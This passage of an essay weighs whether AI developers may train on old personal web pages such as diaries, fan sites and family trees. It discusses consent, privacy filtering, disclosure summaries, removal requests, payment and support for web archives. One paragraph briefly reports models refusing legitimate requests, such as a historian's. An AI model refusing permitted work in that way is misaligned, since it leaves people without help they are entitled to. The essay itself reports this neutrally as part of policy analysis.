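Training on a diary is harder to justify than the medical case because the benefit goes to other people and the diarist loses nothing if the developer waits. Going by the surveys, she would probably want to be asked. In a well-known criticism of John Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not even a weak form of contract. A guess about her answer may help to show that a use is harmless or fair, but it can't give the developer her permission.

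Guesses about whether an author would have consented are much better for some pages than others. Someone who wrote a guide to HTML in 1999 and told visitors to take whatever they liked would probably have been pleased to help more people. A train enthusiast who ran a guestbook and joined a webring wanted strangers to come and learn. A developer can work this out from their pages. A diary with twenty readers gives evidence about whom its author wanted to read it, but almost none about whether she would have minded a model learning from her sentences without revealing them to anyone. The surveys don't settle that either, because the professional writers and Instagram users who answered them were thinking about their incomes, their faces and the companies involved.

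### When asking is impossible

If developers have a duty to leave a page alone unless its author agrees, they can always meet it, even when they can't reach the author. So they can't justify using the page by saying that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Someone who can't reach a neighbour on holiday isn't entitled to borrow her car. Most people would think it fine, though, to pick up the apples rotting under her tree, because she loses nothing and would hardly expect to be asked.

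Laws that deal with unreachable people mostly waive the duty to inform them or ask their consent only if some other condition is met. EU data protection law normally makes a company tell people when it has obtained their data from another source. It lifts that duty if telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then protect their interests in other ways, for instance by announcing publicly what it is doing. US ethics boards can waive consent when the research would be impracticable without the waiver, provided that the risk is minimal. The law that let the British Library publish work by untraceable *Spare Rib* contributors required a diligent search for them first.

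AI developers meet some of these conditions. Asking for consent is impracticable for most early pages, and a model is very unlikely to repeat a page that exists in one copy. But nobody outside the company has judged the risk or the benefit, as an ethics board would. Defenders of open access, such as the EFF, think the lack of outside review hardly matters, since they believe learning from an open page never needed consent.

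Treating silence as a refusal also has a drawback. It would exclude everyone who doesn't reply, including train enthusiasts, diarists, people who have died and people who simply forgot. Hudson and Bruckman's work on chatrooms showed that silence is poor evidence of either refusal or agreement. The default has to depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Wrongly including a page about model trains does its author almost no harm, and that seems enough to justify using it without permission. Wrongly including a diary could matter to the diarist, and the developer loses very little by leaving it out.

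Developers therefore no longer have a duty to ask before using many of the early web's public-minded pages. For diaries, the duty is replaced by a presumption against use, which a developer could overcome by showing an outsider that the risk is negligible and the benefit real. If a diarist's host can still reach her, the host should ask her. The friend's parents she wrote about are in a worse position, because neither her silence nor her consent shows what they want. The developer can justify using the passages about them only by showing how unlikely anyone is to learn something about them from the model.

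## What developers owe the authors

People can be right to use something without asking and still owe its owner something. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone would blame the hiker, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. Developers were in no such danger, but they too may be entitled to train on many old pages and still owe the authors something, and what they owe depends on why they owe it.

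### Reasons for owing anything

If a diarist wrote for twenty friends, and the terms on which she shared the diary still bind strangers, a developer should leave it out of training and honour any notice she put on it. This argument depends on the premise that a small intended audience limits later use, which someone who agrees with the EFF can consistently reject.

Developers have a duty to protect people from harm even if published text is free to use. A novelist may freely read LiveJournals but still shouldn't help an ex-boyfriend find one of the diarists. Likewise, a developer has to keep its model from exposing private people, guard its stored copies of the pages, and test whether its safeguards work.

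Third, developers may owe a fair return to people whose writing made a product more valuable. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to a similar idea, arguing that people can't put their neighbours in debt by giving them benefits they never asked for. That objection doesn't help developers much, because they went out and collected the pages. Their better reply is that the authors lost nothing and that each contributed almost nothing. A payment to the public is therefore easier to defend than a payment to each blogger.

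Fred Berger argued in a 1975 article that gratitude responds to goodwill and not just to a benefit. A diarist writing for her friends meant no kindness to an AI company, but someone who wrote a 1999 guide to HTML did mean to help whoever read it. The case for gratitude is therefore strongest for pages shared on terms that give their authors the least reason to object to training. Nobody can enforce gratitude, but people who defend training as learning from what others gave the world have a reason to thank those who gave it.

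Developers also depend on a common record they didn't make, and heavy users of a shared resource should help maintain it. Defenders of open access have at least as much reason as anyone to accept this, because their position relies on there still being an open web to learn from.

### Leaving out pages that few people linked to

A developer could drop personal pages with few incoming links or include only some of them, using Lin and colleagues' idea that links show how exposed a page already was. For example, a personal page to which n other sites link could enter the corpus with probability

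P(n) = min(1, (n + 1)/10).

Developers would always include a page that nine or more sites link to, and would include a page with no links to it one time in ten. Software can count the links in a crawl, and old diaries are such a small share of a large corpus that the model would hardly change.

Sampling in this way removes nine tenths of the unlinked diaries from the corpus but does nothing for the diarists whose pages remain. It is a reasonable way to reduce total harm, but anyone who thinks the terms on which the diaries were shared still apply should leave them out altogether.

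The main objection is that the rule would exclude obscure amateurs, including gay writers who had good reasons not to be widely linked. Developers could limit the damage by applying the rule only to pages about people's lives, so that an unlinked page about beetles stays in, and by letting authors ask to be included.

The large companies don't describe any filter of this kind. OpenAI writes in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it may train on public blogs, and that it filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. An adult-content filter could also remove harmless pages about gay life, as C4's blocklist did.

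### Removing names and other details

In 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details in text. It looks for private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords. On a standard benchmark it caught 98% of the details, and 94% of what it flagged was correct.

If OpenAI's filter misses only 2% of personal details, there is still about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that it misses at least one in a diary containing 50. Old diaries are probably also harder for it than the benchmark. In another test, on a specialised kind of text, its combined accuracy score was only 54% until OpenAI trained it further on similar examples, which raised the score to 96%. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss ambiguous references. A sentence such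 as "My best friend's parents are splitting up" is private but contains nothing in any of the filter's categories.

Some authors object that cleaning removes too much. Tunney (2024), in *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship*, describes leaving a job at Google to write free software, which earned respect because people saw the author's name at the top of each file. When asked what code Tunney had written, Claude could not say, though it mentioned Tunney's part in a protest on Wall Street. Tunney suspects that developers strip out authors' names as personal information. That is a guess, since a name can appear many times in training data and the model may still learn little about its owner. But a filter that removes names to protect diarists could easily remove the name of a programmer who wanted to be remembered. Developers could reduce the conflict by removing names from diary entries but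 keeping the author's signature on software, guides and other public-minded pages.

### Keeping models quiet about private people

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to stop their models from exposing people's personal information. OpenAI trains its models to decline some requests for information about individuals, even when that information is publicly available. Anthropic writes that preparing text for pretraining can include removing repeated passages and randomising certain sequences, which makes a model less likely to reproduce them. Both measures follow from the duty to prevent harm, so defenders of open access should support them.

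The drawback is that models will sometimes refuse people with good reasons for asking, such as a historian trying to find out who wrote a 1998 page about a local strike. Refusals also vary with the setting, as Fable 5.2's did when researchers asked it to name authors. Refusals offer little protection once a company releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away, so cleaning the corpus before training matters more for those models.

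Companies also owe authors an accurate account of the risk that a model will repeat their writing. OpenAI writes that its models don't keep copies of the sentences they process, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who explains ideas without reciting the textbook. On the same page, it explains that it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data. Cooper and colleagues' tests showed that a model can memorise long stretches of a published book. The risk to a diary that exists in one copy is tiny, but a developer that relies on this assumption should test it, for instance by measuring how often its model completes passages from obscure personal pages, and publish the result. The three companies' public summaries of their training data contain no such figures.

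### What the companies disclose

The EU's AI Act requires those summaries. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requests the names of the large public datasets developers used, their crawlers, and the dates of crawling. A footnote calls for the domain names in the top 10% by amount of content, while the main text calls for a summary of them in "narrative form". The large companies have mostly taken the main text's wording as permission to describe kinds of site without naming any.

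The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI).

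Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) grade the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. According to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, by early December they had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none they could find. The list is preliminary, and it includes a Gemini Flash-Lite model that Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family explicitly covers.

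The table compares summaries from three leading companies: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text collections named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
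| Dates of its own crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a cut-off, January 2025 |
| Main kinds of site crawled | Research, legal, government, document-sharing, "community and general-interest" and regional sites | Technical documentation, software, reference, document-sharing and maths sites | Educational, government, legal and research sites |
| Filtering of personal information | Yes, method not described | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
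| AIAL's grades (transparency, usefulness) | C+, D+ | C, D+ | C+, C |

A former blogger would learn little from any of these summaries. OpenAI's starting date is puzzling, because the company was founded in 2015 and its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* dates its data collection to about 2018. Perhaps the earlier date covers pages that somebody else had crawled, in which case OpenAI could have old LiveJournal entries that were still online in 2013. Google owns Blogger, but its summary doesn't mention the service.

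Even a full list of domains wouldn't help much. Blogspot.com is the largest domain in Common Crawl and would certainly be on a list drawn from it, but a blogger still couldn't tell whether the corpus included her blog among the hundreds of thousands there. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers don't specify which of Common Crawl's many releases they used. Naming them would be more useful, because the releases are public and people could check whether their pages were in the raw text. It would take the company almost no effort.

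Developers object that details about their data are trade secrets, and the Commission accepted this in part. Smaller developers, which have less to fear from competitors, have disclosed more. AIAL gave two Pleias models top marks for both qualities, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored nearly as high. Authors have a separate reason not to want complete disclosure, because a published list of every page in a corpus would help people find forgotten diaries.

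### Letting authors look up their pages

A developer could answer questions about single pages privately, and image datasets have offered something similar. LAION's creators built a text search for LAION-5B so that people could find their own pictures, and Hugging Face connected CommonPool to a tool for searching it and requesting removal. Hong and colleagues object that such tools put the work on the people in the data, who must first suspect that they are there, and that anyone can also use the tools to look for someone else's personal details. When one person found their leaked medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

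A safer tool would accept only a page's full address or a long passage from it, never a name. Someone who can supply either has usually seen the page already, so the answer reveals little beyond whether the corpus includes it. Anthropic says it doesn't link its training data to particular people, which limits its ability to find what relates to someone who makes a request. That is a good reason why it can't search by person, but it could still check an address.

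The Commission recommends that companies voluntarily tell copyright holders and others, when asked, whether they used particular domains. To do the same for individual pages, a developer would have to keep a list of the addresses it used, even if it deleted the text after training. Answering requests wouldn't help people who have forgotten their old pages, so a developer can't assume that people who don't ask have agreed.

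### Taking a page out

Keeping a page out of later models is fairly easy. A developer can store a list of addresses and passages that authors want excluded and check each new corpus against it. The list needs passages because a copy of a page on a mirror site has a different address. Someone might falsely claim to have written a page they dislike, but the damage would be small, since the page would stay on the web.

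A finished model is much harder to change. Training spreads a page's influence across billions of weights. The only certain way to remove it is to retrain the model without the page, which no company will do for one diary. Researchers have methods for making a model behave as though it had never been trained on a text, but it is hard to prove that no trace of the text remains. Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A developer can honestly promise to leave the page out next time and to block any output from the current model that reveals something about its author.

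OpenAI's procedure for private individuals offers only the second of these. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI asks people for the details that appeared, links to the chats that contained them, reasons for removal and proof of identity. It then considers, among other things, how old and sensitive the information is and whether the person was a child at the time. Those are good criteria for old diaries. But a diarist whose writing ChatGPT has never repeated has no chat to link to, and if she wrote under a nickname, proving her identity would tie the diary to her legal name.

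Anthropic accepts requests to delete personal data but warns that these rights are limited and the process is complex. It also says it may reuse training material for newer models, so an exclusion list would remain useful.

### Credit and payment

Individual credit suits authors like Tunney, whose software licence requires people who copy the code to keep the author's notice. Developers could preserve authors' names on such work, and a chatbot that quotes or closely follows one page could link to it. They can't truthfully credit a chatbot's sentence to a diarist who supplied one part in 7.5 billion of the corpus, and naming her could do harm. Developers could thank diarists without exposing anyone by publicly acknowledging the services and communities that a model learned from. This would cost almost nothing, and critics could fairly call it a cheap substitute for money.

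Individual payment fails on arithmetic. Suppose a company set aside a billion dollars and divided it by token across a 15-trillion-token corpus. The author of a 2,000-token diary would get

1,000,000,000 × 2,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.13 dollars.

At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, finding her with an AI agent would cost at least seven times as much, and the search could expose her. President Trump made a related objection in 2025, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that companies can't be expected to negotiate thousands of contracts for everything a model reads.

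This doesn't count against collective payment, which needs no contracts with authors. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the AI leaders who think the public should share in the wealth later, perhaps through higher taxes on AI or a guaranteed income. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog suggest that lawmakers could learn from the law of unjust enrichment, which makes people give up gains they obtained unfairly at someone else's expense. That law fits professional writers better than diarists, whose loss is hard to identify. A tax would suit the claim that AI rests on everybody's language and knowledge. But it would be a weak way to repay bloggers, because everyone would receive the same amount whether or not they had written anything, and only if the promised wealth arrives.

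### Supporting web archives

Developers could give the authors something more specific in return by paying to preserve their pages. Developers draw on Common Crawl's free archive, and they can use a GeoCities page only because volunteers and librarians copied the site before it closed. They have also made archiving harder by giving news sites a reason to block the Wayback Machine. Solove and Hartzog fear that the web will divide into walled gardens as more companies restrict access to protect their data.

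Developers' duty includes giving money to web archives and not using them to get around a site's refusal. Grants could pay for storage and for staff to help people find or withdraw their old pages. These sums would be tiny next to the cost of training a leading model. The main objection is that archives funded by AI companies would look like their suppliers, which would give more sites a reason to block the archives. Developers could reduce that danger by giving through an independent foundation and getting no right to the data in return. Archive funding can't replace removal for authors who want their pages to disappear.

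### A graded rule and four invented pages

Developers could combine these duties in a rule with three levels: use the page, use it after removing details about people, or leave it out. Every page they use would get the basic protections, including removal of duplicates and contact details.

A page starts at "use" if its author seems to have wanted strangers to read it, judging by links from other sites, a guestbook or an invitation to copy. A personal page without such signs starts at "leave out". Sensitive or identifying information about private people moves a page one level towards exclusion, and so does evidence that a child wrote it. An author's notice or request overrides the starting point but can't waive protection for other people.

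For example, a fan site about a science-fiction series might have 400 other sites linking to it and an author who signs with a nickname and tells visitors to take whatever they like. A developer can use the site and keep the nickname, but should remove the names and email addresses that 300 visitors left in the guestbook.

The rule leaves out a public online diary that a 31-year-old woman kept in 2002 about her depression and a colleague she disliked. No other site linked to the diary, and a mirror site put it back online after its host closed.

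A fourteen-year-old's journal from 2004 has links from 60 other journals, all by classmates on the same service who added one another as friends. A developer that only counted links would treat the journal as public, but these links are poor evidence that she wanted strangers to read it, so the page starts at "leave out". Even if a developer mistook the links for an invitation, her age and an entry about a friend's self-harm would move the page down two levels and exclude it.

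The last page is a family tree that a retired man put on GeoCities before he died in 2006. He asked visitors to pass it on to cousins and to mention his name. It lists 900 relatives, about 140 of them still living, with birth dates and mothers' maiden names, which banks have often used for security questions. These details move the page from "use" down to "use after removing details". A general privacy filter might also delete the man's own name and the names of ancestors born in 1790, so a better rule would hide only people who could still be alive, as genealogists commonly do. Even then, a model can't pass the family tree on to his cousins. Developers can best honour his request by helping an archive keep the whole page, with his name on it, and letting living relatives ask for their entries to be hidden.

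The three views would treat these pages as follows.

| Page | Defenders of open access | Contextual integrity | Archivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan site | Use it | Use it, since the author was writing for any fan | Use it and credit the site |
| Adult's diary | Use it, but stop the model from repeating it or naming her | Leave it out unless the public benefit outweighs the breach | Preserve it with limited search; leave it out of training until tests show that nobody can trace her |
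| Fourteen-year-old's journal | Use it with stronger safeguards, or leave it out as a precaution | Leave it out unless the adult author agrees | Leave it out, and contact the author if that is safe |
| Genealogy page | Use it without living relatives' details | Use what concerns the dead; the living never agreed | Preserve the page and his name; train without living relatives' details |

All three would let a developer use the fan site and would protect the living people on the genealogy page. They also agree that no model should recite either diary or help anyone identify its author, and that nobody should publish a corpus in which strangers can search for the diarists by name. Defenders of open access can accept all of this without believing that a small audience limits later use.

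The clearest disagreement is over using the adult's diary. People who defend its use might still reasonably leave it out, since doing so reduces the risk to her and barely affects the model. They have a better reason to oppose making exclusion a legal requirement, because small developers, historians and volunteer archivists might struggle to sort every page they collect. A law could avoid much of this problem by covering only companies that train large commercial models and leaving archives and research collections to their existing ethics rules.
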